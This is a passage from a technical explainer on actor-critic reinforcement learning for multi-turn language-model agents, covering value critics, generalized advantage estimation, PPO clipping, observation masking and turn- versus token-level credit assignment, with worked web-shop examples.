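# Actor-critic training of language-model agents: how a critic evaluates actions over many turns

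## What an actor and a critic are, and why many turns make training harder

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that tend to bring high rewards more likely. Actor-critic methods do this with two models. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic predicts how much reward is still to come. The algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. Many papers call the actor the policy and the critic the value model.

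A language-model agent is an actor that works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a response, such as a tool call, a command or a message, and the environment (a website, say, or a computer terminal) returns an observation. The model reads the observation and writes its next response. A full interaction, from the task prompt to the end, is an episode, also called a trajectory or a rollout. Often the only reward comes when the episode is over.

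### An agent in a web shop

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), which presents an early method for training such agents over many turns, gives the example of a web agent that can issue commands like "search[queen-sized bed, black]". The agent earns a reward of 1 if it buys the correct item and 0 otherwise. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated store of this kind, built from 1.18 million real products and about 12,000 written shopping instructions. On its search page the agent can only type a query, and on every other page it can only click a button. Clicking "Buy" ends the episode.

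If the task is to buy a black queen-sized bed, a successful episode might run like this:

| Turn | The agent's response | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search[queen-sized bed, black] | A page of results | 0 |
| 2 | Click on a product title | The product's page, with colour options | 0 |
| 3 | Choose "black" | The same page, with black selected | 0 |
| 4 | Click "Buy" | None; the episode ends | 1 |

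The real WebShop gives a reward from 0 to 1, depending on how many of the requested attributes and options the purchase matches and whether the price is low enough, so a suitable bed in the wrong colour still earns some reward. The all-or-nothing version is easier to reason about, and many agent tasks work that way.

Reinforcement learning models an episode as a decision process. At turn $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the environment moves to the next state. For a language-model agent, the state is usually the whole interaction so far: the task, the agent's earlier responses and everything the environment has returned. *ClawGym II* (2026) defines both the actor and the critic over this history. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does the same and takes the complete response as the action.

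The history gives the agent only partial information about the true state of the shop. Yao and colleagues give each product attributes that count towards the reward but that the agent never sees as such. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) therefore models agent tasks as partially observable decision processes, in which the agent gets only observations of the environment's state. This limits any critic that reads the same history as the actor. Two episodes with identical histories so far can still end differently, and such a critic can at best predict the average result.

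### The same episode as turns and as tokens

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. The episode in the table has four actions if each response counts as one action. If each token counts as an action instead, and the agent writes 500 tokens of reasoning before every command, the same four turns contain about 2,000 actions.

Zhou and colleagues treat the two readings as one process inside another. In the outer process an action is a whole response, and in the inner one the actions are "search", then "[", then "queen", and so on. The rule for probabilities connects them. As *T2SPO* (2026) sets out, the probability of a response of $L$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it:

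$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{L}\pi_\theta(a_{t,k}\mid s_t,a_{t,<k})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the actor and $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so raising the log-probability of a response means raising the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Observations appear on the right-hand side only as part of the state. Because the agent did not generate them, implementations mask them out of the actor's training loss.

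The two readings differ in how one state follows another. Within a response, the next state is the current text plus one token. Between responses, a block of text arrives from outside, and the actor does not directly control its contents.

Real tasks are much longer than the bed purchase. Typical agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 tokens or more, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment (working out which actions caused a result). In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

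### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the last turn, $T$:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ and a single reward at the end, the return is the same from every turn of an episode. In the shop, the return is 1 from every turn of a successful episode and 0 from every turn of a failed one.

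An actor chooses its responses partly at random, so the same state can lead to different returns. The value of a state is the average return from that state when the actor continues as usual. The action value is the average return if the agent first takes a particular action and then continues as usual. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s],\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[G_t\mid s_t=s,\,a_t=a],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

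With an all-or-nothing reward and no discounting, $V$ and $Q$ are probabilities of success. Suppose the agent has reached the results page and chooses between two beds. The first is the right one, and if the agent clicks on it, it buys it correctly 80% of the time. The second comes only in a smaller size, but the agent sometimes notices and goes back, so it still succeeds 20% of the time. If the agent picks each bed half the time, the value of the results page is 0.5. Clicking on the right bed has an advantage of +0.3, and clicking on the wrong one −0.3.

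These numbers depend on the actor. If training raises its chance of clicking on the right bed to 90% and changes nothing else, the value of the page rises to 0.74 and the advantage of the right click shrinks to +0.06. A critic therefore has to keep learning for as long as the actor does.

### What the training maximises

Training aims to find the parameters $\theta$ that maximize the expected return, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a complete episode that the actor generates and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. Policy-gradient methods find the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise $J$ fastest, then take a step in that direction.

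Estimating the gradient does not require a model of the shop, even though the shop's answers affect the result. The log-probability of an episode is a sum of terms for the agent's actions and terms for the environment's answers, and only the agent's terms depend on $\theta$. The simplest estimate of the gradient therefore multiplies the reward of an episode by the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of its actions.

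This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Take an agent that already succeeds nine times in ten. Every success pushes up the probability of everything the agent did, good or bad, while the rare failures push nothing down. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, and a constant push on all of them cancels out. With the success rate as the baseline, a success counts for +0.1 and a failure for −0.9. If the baseline is the value of each state, what remains is an estimate of the advantage, and the policy gradient becomes:

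$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,A(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In words: raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, and lower it where the advantage is negative.

The true advantages are unknown, so training uses the critic to help estimate them. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). In its actor-critic version, the current actor first generates a batch of experience. The algorithm combines the observed rewards with the critic's predictions to estimate an advantage for each action, usually using generalized advantage estimation. It then updates the actor, limiting how much a change in any action's probability can improve the training objective, and trains the critic to bring its predictions closer to the returns. The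 cycle then repeats with the updated actor.

The formula averages over episodes generated by the current actor. Learning from such episodes is on-policy, and learning from episodes of older or different actors is off-policy. PPO is close to on-policy. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, that policy-gradient methods for language models use recently generated samples and do not keep a long-term store of experience. Discarding old episodes is wasteful when each one requires slow interaction with a web server or a person, so Zhou and colleagues keep every past interaction and train their critic on all of them. The distinction is also less clear in large systems. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that when generation and training run in parallel, the actor may change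 several times before a long episode finishes.

### Late rewards, shared credit and chance

Nothing in these formulas depends on how long an episode is, but length makes the estimates much worse.

Training over many turns is harder partly because the reward arrives late. Djuhera and colleagues describe a web agent that finds the item, opens its page, picks the right colour and then fails to click "Buy Now", so its reward is zero. If training uses the return alone, the three correct steps look as bad as the mistake. An accurate critic would identify the mistake, because its prediction would be high after the third step and drop only after the fourth. But the critic has to learn those predictions from the same late rewards, and Djuhera and colleagues note that values are hard to learn when the intermediate rewards carry no information.

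Late rewards are a bigger problem when many actions share them. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Over enough episodes such errors cancel out, since good actions turn up in successes more often than bad ones do. The number of episodes needed depends on how noisy the gradient estimate is. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the simple gradient estimate has an upper bound proportional to the number of actions. The estimate adds up one random term per action and multiplies the sum by the final reward.

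Such a bound only sets an upper limit on the noise, so Wei and colleagues also measured the noise directly, in two simulated control tasks and without a critic in the estimate. They divided the variance of the gradient estimate by the squared size of its average, which indicates roughly how many episodes a batch needs before the signal stands out. When they lengthened episodes from 5 actions to 200, this ratio rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum, a task of swinging up a pole, and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. These are increases of about 41 and 28 times for 40 times more actions. The actors were small networks, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to language models, but the increase is consistent with the theory.

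The environment can also add randomness. Li and colleagues argue that because an agent does not fully control its interactions, returns vary more than they do when a model writes a single answer. WebShop lacks this source of variation because its pages and search engine are deterministic, so any difference between two attempts at a task comes from the agent's own random choices. On a live site, the bed could sell out between turn 2 and turn 4, and the agent would earn nothing despite making four good choices. The action value $Q$ averages over such events, so the advantage of a good choice stays positive however one episode ends. A critic needs many episodes to learn that average, and with only a few it may give low values to good actions that happened to be followed by bad luck.

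### From PPO to GRPO, and back to critics

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. Language-model developers started using PPO around 2022 for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the actor's answers. According to Zhang, each answer was a single response of around 500 tokens, and the critic supplied a baseline at each token.

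The critic was expensive, however. It was typically another language model of about the same size as the actor. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave this as one reason for dropping it, along with the difficulty of training a critic to be accurate at every token when only the last one receives a reward. Its replacement was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO lets the actor attempt the same task several times and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the attempt receives that one number:

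$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts to buy the bed succeed, every token in the two successes gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in the six failures gets about −0.58.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model that learned long mathematical reasoning with GRPO, gives another argument against critics. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. Wei and colleagues write that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after the model's success.

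The group comparison has weaknesses that became clear in training agents, and *ProCAP* (2026) lists two. It rewards harmful turns in successful episodes and penalises useful turns in failed ones, and it gives no signal when all attempts at a task have the same outcome. An experiment by Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, gives some idea of how much giving every turn the same credit can lower performance, even over two turns. They used forms of GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia once and then answer a question. The model's exact-match score was 0.33 when they merged the rewards for the search and the answer into one score per episode, and 0.50 when they credited the search turn with its own reward as well as the final result. With a reward for the final answer alone, the model stopped using the search tool successfully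 and scored zero.

Groups also have practical drawbacks for long episodes. Hou and colleagues note that training on a group has to wait for its slowest attempt, and that some environments allow only one attempt per task.

Work on critics for agents picked up again in late 2025. In December, Li and colleagues returned to PPO with a critic that evaluates whole turns. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues described a critic-based method that learns from one episode per task. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used this method in its agent training. *SAPO* (August 2026) uses a single model as both actor and critic, which avoids the memory needed for a second network. Doubts about the critic's accuracy have been harder to resolve. *FOCUS* (October 2026) addresses them by generating extra continuations from the states where they should reduce the critic's error most.

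## How the critic's predictions become the actor's objective

Each training iteration collects episodes, estimates advantages from them and updates the actor and the critic. The critic's predictions affect the actor only through the advantage estimates. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard way to calculate advantages. Two years later, PPO added a safer way to update the actor.

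### From episodes to predictions

While the actor generates, the system records each token, the probability the actor gave it, and any reward. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a critic that predicts values for both turns and tokens. The actor generates 128 episodes per update, one for each of 128 tasks.

The critic then processes the episodes. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number at each position. That number depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a response gives a prediction for every token. Chen and colleagues take the value of a turn from the last position before the response begins, and the value for each later token from the position just before it. Taking the values one position later would make each prediction depend on the action it should help to judge, and the argument for subtracting the prediction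 would then fail.

### Why subtracting a prediction is safe

That a baseline $b(s)$ leaves the average gradient unchanged takes one line to prove:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The first step uses the identity $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, so the probability in the average cancels the one in the denominator. The baseline moves outside the sum because it is the same for every action. Schulman and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action but not on the action itself.

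The results page from the bed example, where two equally likely clicks lead to success 80% and 20% of the time, shows how this reduces the noise. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of the right click, controls the choice. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the right click and −0.5 for the wrong one. Different baselines give these gradient estimates:

| Baseline | Average of the estimate | Variance of the estimate |
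|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5, the true value of the page | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2, a return the agent can never get | 0.15 | 0.60 |

With the true value as the baseline, training needs about 40% as many episodes to reach the same precision. The absurd baseline makes the estimate much noisier but doesn't change its average. As long as the critic serves only as a baseline, its mistakes increase the number of episodes needed but don't bias the actor's updates.

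### Bootstrapping and the bias it brings

A baseline does nothing about the noise that comes after an action. In an episode of 64 turns, the return from turn 3 also depends on 61 later responses and on everything the environment sends back. Bootstrapping removes much of this noise by using the critic's next prediction in place of the rewards still to come. The result is the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

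$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for action $a_t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t+1})$ are the critic's predictions before this action and before the next one. After the last action, no rewards remain to be predicted, so $V(s_{t+1})$ is zero. The residual measures how much the action and the environment's response changed the expected return.

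If the critic's predictions are correct, the residual equals the advantage on average, because $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$ averages to the action value $Q(s_t,a_t)$. A critic that predicts only state values is therefore enough to judge actions. Schulman and colleagues prefer a state-value critic to one that predicts $Q$ directly, partly because a state-value function has a smaller input and is easier to learn.

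An error in $V(s_t)$ does not bias the average gradient, because that term is a baseline, but an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ can, because the next state depends on the action. Suppose the critic ignores bed sizes and scores the wrong product page higher because of its photograph, giving it 0.6 and the right page 0.4. The value of the results page is still 0.5, so the right click gets a residual of −0.1 and the wrong click +0.1. The average gradient is now −0.05, where the true one is +0.15. Training makes the wrong click more likely, and unless the critic improves, collecting more episodes only makes the estimate of this wrong direction more precise. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because, even with unlimited data, a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution that is not even a local optimum.

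### Generalized advantage estimation

Between the single residual and the full return lies a range of compromises. The algorithm can observe two rewards and then bootstrap, or three, or any number $k$. Summing residuals produces exactly these estimates, because the predictions in the middle cancel. With two terms:

$$\delta_t+\gamma\delta_{t+1}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2V(s_{t+2})-V(s_t)$$

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages over all choices of $k$, giving the $k$-step estimate a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. The average simplifies to one sum, which a program can compute by working backwards from the last action $T$:

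$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1},\qquad \hat{A}_{T+1}=0$$

The hat on $\hat{A}_t$ marks an estimate, and $l$ is the number of actions after $t$ at which a residual occurs. With $\lambda=0$, the estimate is just the action's own residual, which has low noise but depends fully on the critic's next prediction. With $\lambda=1$, all the later predictions cancel, and the estimate is the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the gradient.

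Both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the weight of distant events, but a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only where the critic is wrong. A $\gamma$ below 1 changes the actor's objective, so it introduces bias even with a perfect critic if the aim is the undiscounted return. Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate values of $\lambda$, between 0.96 and 0.99, worked best for teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Relying on the single residual gave too much bias. When the task was to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. These experiments used small networks and gave rewards at every step, so the numbers don't carry over to agents that get one reward after thousands of tokens.

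### Three turns, worked through

Suppose an agent searches, clicks on a product and buys it, with each response counting as one action. There is no discount, and the purchase earns a reward of 1. The critic predicts 0.4 before the search. Good results raise its prediction to 0.7, and a product page that leaves the size unclear lowers it to 0.5. The residuals are $0.7-0.4=0.3$ for the search, $0.5-0.7=-0.2$ for the click and $1-0.5=0.5$ for the purchase.

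| | Turn 1: search | Turn 2: click | Turn 3: buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value before the turn | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TD residual | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For $\lambda=0.8$, the calculation starts with the last turn, whose advantage is 0.5. The second turn gets $-0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.2$, and the first gets $0.3+0.8\times0.2=0.46$.

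The click's advantage is $-0.2+0.5\lambda$, so training discourages the click when $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and encourages it when $\lambda$ is above 0.4. GRPO would give all three turns the same advantage.

Neither sign is wrong in itself. Suppose the critic is right that the agent succeeds half the time from this product page. With $\lambda=1$, the click gets $1-0.7=+0.3$ in the successful half of the episodes and $0-0.7=-0.7$ in the other half. The average is −0.2, which is what $\lambda=0$ gives in every episode. If the critic is wrong and the agent nearly always succeeds from this page, the click was fine, but $\lambda=0$ discourages it every time, while $\lambda=1$ encourages it on average.

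If the episode had failed with the same predictions, the last residual would be −0.5. With $\lambda=0$, the search would still get +0.3, because it led to a page from which the critic predicted success. With $\lambda=1$, it would get −0.4.

### Updating the actor

The policy gradient applies only to the actor that generated the batch. After one gradient step the actor is slightly different, yet collecting new episodes for every step would be slow. PPO therefore takes several steps on each batch, and it tracks how far the actor has moved with a probability ratio for each action:

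$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The numerator is the action's probability under the current parameters $\theta$. The denominator is its probability under $\theta_{\mathrm{old}}$, the parameters that generated the episode. PPO then maximises the clipped objective that Schulman and colleagues introduced in the PPO paper:

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

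Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the actions in the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer of those two bounds, where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. The advantages stay fixed during these steps. At the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient of the objective is the ordinary policy gradient with $\hat{A}_t$ as the advantage, and clipping can only affect later steps.

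In the example, the purchase has an advantage of 0.5. Its contribution to the objective grows from 0.5 to 0.6 as its probability rises by 20%, and further increases in probability add nothing. The click has an advantage of −0.2, and its contribution rises from −0.2 to −0.16 as its probability falls by 20%, then stays there. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when an action's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If updates to other actions have raised the click's probability by 50%, the clipped term is −0.24 and the unclipped term is −0.3. The objective uses the lower value, −0.3, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

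Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio past the limit, but the ratio can still cross it because all actions share the same parameters, and a step that favours one action can carry another's ratio too far. In the original tests, Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random actor got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at $\epsilon=0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, it was −0.39, because training on one task made the actor much worse than random.

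Agent training usually applies the ratio and the clip to each token, but Li and colleagues use one ratio for the complete response. When the advantage is negative, the minimum does not limit the penalty for an action whose probability has risen sharply, so Chen and colleagues cap the penalty at three times the advantage. On three of their four benchmarks, they also penalise the actor for drifting from its initial model.

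### Updating the critic

The critic trains by regression. For each action, the algorithm sets a target and minimises the squared difference between the critic's prediction and that target:

$$\hat{G}_t=V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_t)+\hat{A}_t,\qquad L(\phi)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat{G}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the critic's parameters and $V_{\mathrm{old}}$ is its prediction before the update. With $\lambda=1$ the target is the return, which is 1 for all three turns of the example. With $\lambda=0.8$ the targets are 0.86, 0.9 and 1, so the critic learns partly from its own later predictions. Schulman and colleagues trained their critic on plain returns and noticed no difference when they tried the mixed targets. The choice has larger effects in long episodes, and some methods use different values of $\lambda$ for the actor and the critic.

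The algorithm has to compute the advantages before the critic trains on the batch. If the critic trained first and fitted the example episode perfectly, all three predictions would be 1, every residual would be 0, and the actor would learn nothing from its success. Schulman and colleagues point out this extreme case, and milder overfitting would bias the gradient in the same way. Chen and colleagues fix both the advantages and the critic's targets before updating either model.

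The actor often receives normalized advantages. In verl, an open-source library for this kind of training, the code adds the raw advantages to the old values to get the critic's targets, then subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides them by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average can flip the sign of a small advantage. It changes little if the critic is accurate, because the average is already close to zero. If the critic underestimates most states, nearly every action looks better than expected, and the subtraction removes much of that shared error.

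### What changes when the environment answers

Search agents illustrate why observations are masked out of the actor's loss. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to call a search engine while answering questions. The search results become part of the text that the model continues, so a standard implementation would also change the model's probability of generating the retrieved passages. After a correct answer, for example, training would make the model more likely to write those passages itself. Jin and colleagues therefore mask out the retrieved tokens and average the PPO objective over only the tokens the model generated. They report that this stabilises training. Later work on search agents, such as *PiCA* (2026), still uses this masked objective.

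Chen and colleagues use the same mask for the actor and the critic, so the critic also has training targets only at tokens the agent generated. These tokens include the agent's reasoning and formatting, up to the token that ends the response. Both models still read the observations, and the mask only prevents training from treating them as the agent's actions.

At token level, each reward must also be assigned to a specific token. Chen and colleagues assign a turn's reward to the last generated token of its response and give all the earlier tokens zero. If the episode has a single reward at the end, only its last generated token receives that reward, and the training signal for every other token comes through the critic's predictions and the backward recursion.

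At the end of each response, that recursion meets an observation. The next token in the text is the first word of the environment's answer, where the critic has no training target. Hou and colleagues therefore connect the last token of one response directly to the first token of the next. Their skip-observation GAE uses two equations at this boundary. Let $a_{t,L}$ be the last token of response $t$, let $a_{t+1,1}$ be the first token of the next response, and let $V$ be the critic's prediction at each of these positions:

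$$\delta_{t,L}=r_t+\gamma V(a_{t+1,1})-V(a_{t,L})$$

$$\hat{A}(a_{t,L})=\delta_{t,L}+\gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}(a_{t+1,1})$$

Within a response, the ordinary recursion applies. The code in verl implements the same rule with the mask. It moves backwards through the tokens and leaves the next value and the running advantage unchanged at each observation token.

The jump matters most when $\lambda$ is below 1. Without it, each observation token would multiply the signal from later turns by $\lambda$ once more. With $\lambda=0.99$ and no discount, a 1,000-token web page would shrink that signal to about 0.00004 of its size, even though the agent took no action in between. With $\lambda=1$ and no discount, the predictions inside the observation would cancel even without the jump.

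The jump removes only some of the randomness in the environment's feedback, although Hou and colleagues write that it filters this randomness out. It skips the critic's unreliable predictions in the middle of the page, but which page the agent gets still depends on chance. The prediction $V(a_{t+1,1})$ comes after the observation, so it reflects whatever the environment returned. If a click opens a page that shows the bed has sold out, the prediction falls, and the drop counts against the last token of the click.

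### Advantages within a response and across turns

Some training systems store each turn as a separate example, with the history as the prompt and the response as the text to train on. An ordinary GAE routine stops at the end of each example, so connecting the turns takes extra work. A common shortcut is to copy the episode's final reward to the last token of every response and run GAE within each response alone. Chen and colleagues call a baseline that works this way "PPO". Their other baseline, PPO*, runs GAE across the turns and skips the observations.

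If each response in the three-turn example is a single token, the shortcut gives every response a final reward of 1 and uses no next value. The advantages are $1-0.4=0.6$, $1-0.7=0.3$ and $1-0.5=0.5$ for any $\lambda$, the same as GAE across turns gives with $\lambda=1$. In longer responses $\lambda$ does affect the advantages, but it only mixes predictions from within the same response. If $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the two methods give identical advantages for every token.

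With a lower $\lambda$, GAE across turns and the shortcut can disagree about a turn. GAE across turns can discourage the click even in a successful episode, because the critic's prediction fell after it. With the shortcut, the last token of a response in a successful episode never gets a negative advantage unless the critic predicted more than the full reward. The shortcut therefore encourages a mistake that the agent later repaired, and only failed episodes discourage it. The failures balance this out on average, so the shortcut is still correct. It avoids the bias of bootstrapping from one turn to the next, but it is noisier and makes less use of the critic, whose prediction may have fallen as soon as the product page opened.

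The published scores don't show which version is better in practice. For 7-billion-parameter models on WebShop, Chen and colleagues list a success rate of 68.7% for PPO with the shortcut and 74.8% for PPO*. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, PPO did better in some categories, completing 92.5% of the cleaning tasks compared with 77.4% for PPO*. However, Chen and colleagues ran PPO* themselves but took the PPO scores from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which used its own evaluation procedure, so the differences may come from the setup as much as from the way GAE handles turns.

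## Judging each token, each turn, or both

Running GAE across the observations does not determine what counts as one action. A 200-token response can get a separate advantage for each token, a single advantage that all its tokens share, or a shared advantage with a small correction for each token. PPO for language models has usually evaluated each token. Turn-PPO, from December 2025, evaluates each turn, and three methods published between July and October 2026 combine the two levels.

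The levels are closely related. Let $V_{t,i}$ be the critic's prediction just before token $i$ of response $t$, and $\delta_{t,i}$ that token's TD residual, with no discount. When Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add up the residuals within a response, all the predictions in the middle cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\delta_{t,i}=r_t+V_{t+1,1}-V_{t,1}$$

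Only the residual of the whole turn remains, so turn-level GAE doesn't use the critic's predictions from partway through a response. It gives the response the same advantage that token-level GAE would give its first token if $\lambda$ were 1 within the response and took its usual value only at the end.

This protects the actor from the critic's errors in the middle of a response. Ren and colleagues construct a case in which such errors reverse the update. A response has four tokens, and the first one determines whether the expected reward is 0.55 or 0.45. The critic correctly predicts 0.5 at the start, but then predicts 0.35 after the better token and 0.65 after the worse one. The better token therefore has a residual of −0.15. With a token-level $\lambda$ of 0.8, the last token's residual of +0.2 adds only $0.8^3\times0.2\approx0.10$ to the better token's advantage. That advantage is about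 −0.05, so training discourages the better choice. The turn-level advantage is $0.55-0.5=+0.05$.

Turn-level GAE also loses information by ignoring the critic's predictions within a turn. Suppose the agent reasons well for the first 190 tokens of a 200-token turn, then types the wrong colour into its command. An accurate critic's prediction would drop at the colour, so token-level GAE could penalise that word and spare most of the reasoning. Turn-level GAE gives all 200 tokens the same penalty, an error that cancels out only over many episodes.

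### How far later results reach

Whether $\lambda$ applies per token or per turn also determines how quickly it shrinks the signal from later turns. With a token-level $\lambda$ of 0.95, a residual that occurs after a 200-token response is multiplied by $0.95^{200}\approx0.000035$ by the time it reaches the start of that response. With a turn-level $\lambda$ of 0.8, it is multiplied by only 0.8, so the smaller $\lambda$ shrinks the signal far less.

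To get the same result with tokens, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.9989, and that value would suit only responses of one length. If the agent reasoned for 2,000 tokens before its next command, the signal would shrink to about 0.11 of its original size. Little of the signal from later turns would then reach earlier ones, even though the agent took only one action in the environment.

With a small $\lambda$, an action can still get credit for later rewards through the critic's next predictions, but only if those predictions are good. Ren and colleagues describe the nominal reach of GAE as $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, which is 20 tokens for $\lambda = 0.95$ and five turns for $\lambda = 0.8$. With a reach of 20 tokens, the estimate for the first word of a response depends mostly on what the critic predicts a few words later, long before the environment responds.

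Li and colleagues conclude that token-level PPO for agents has to keep both $\lambda$ and the discount $\gamma$ at 1, because with any reduction almost no signal from the final reward reaches the early tokens, and training diverges. Turn-PPO can use lower values. In their tests on WebShop with a small model that reasons at length, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$ per turn worked best. Hou and colleagues address the problem at the token level by setting $\lambda=1-1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the length in tokens, so the signal shrinks to about half over the full text regardless of its length.

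### One advantage per turn: Turn-PPO

In Turn-PPO, by Li and colleagues, the critic makes one prediction per turn, at the last token of the observation, just before the agent starts to write. GAE then runs over these predictions, treating each response as one action, as in the three-turn shopping example. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The critic trains only at the last token of each observation, and its target is the discounted return from that turn onward. The method requires no more computation than token-level PPO, because the actor and critic still process the same text and only the losses change.

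Li and colleagues argue that this makes the critic's task easier. They expect a token-level critic to learn averaged, less accurate values because it has to handle both single-token steps and jumps across observations. The argument is weaker than it looks for their baseline. With $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ at 1, the target at each token is the return, regardless of which kind of step comes next. Predicting the return may still be harder from the middle of a sentence than from a complete observation, but that difficulty doesn't come from mixing the two kinds of step.

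Turn-PPO did better than token-level PPO in all five comparisons. The gains were slight on WebShop, where the average reward rose from 0.73 to 0.75 with a 3-billion-parameter model, from 0.77 to 0.80 with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.54 to 0.55 when the smaller model reasoned at length. They were larger on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The average reward there rose from 1.93 to 2.29 with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 2.90 to 3.74 with a 7-billion-parameter one. But Turn-PPO differs from token-level PPO in its advantages, the positions where its critic trains, and its probability ratios, so these scores don't show how much each difference contributed to the gains.

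### A weighted mix with one critic: HyGAE

Because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, multiplying it by the turn's advantage is the same as multiplying each token's term by that advantage. Turn-level and token-level training thus push on the same terms and differ only in the weights. From this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Advantage Estimation with Unified Critic for VLM Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, derive a method called HyGAE, which trains vision-language models (models that read images as well as text) with a weighted average of the two advantages:

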